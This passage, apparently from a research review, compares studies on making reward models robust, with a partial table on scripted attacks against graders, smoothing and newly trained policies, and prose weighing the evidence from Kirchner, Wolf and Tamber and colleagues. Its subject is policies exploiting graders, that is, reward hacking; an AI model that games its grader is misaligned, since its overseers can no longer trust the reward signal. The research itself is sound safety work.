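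| Tamber and colleagues | yes | yes, smoothing | scripted attacks on every grader; new policies for the ordinary and combined ones |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | no | yes | help to a solver; a new policy for the full version only |

Kirchner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of training examples can make a grader more robust, because they kept the starting weights and amount of training fixed. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with iterated RLHF also suggest this. Tamber and colleagues came closest to the full comparison, but they did not train policies against their smoothing-only model or against a model trained without smoothing on the same attack examples as the combined model.
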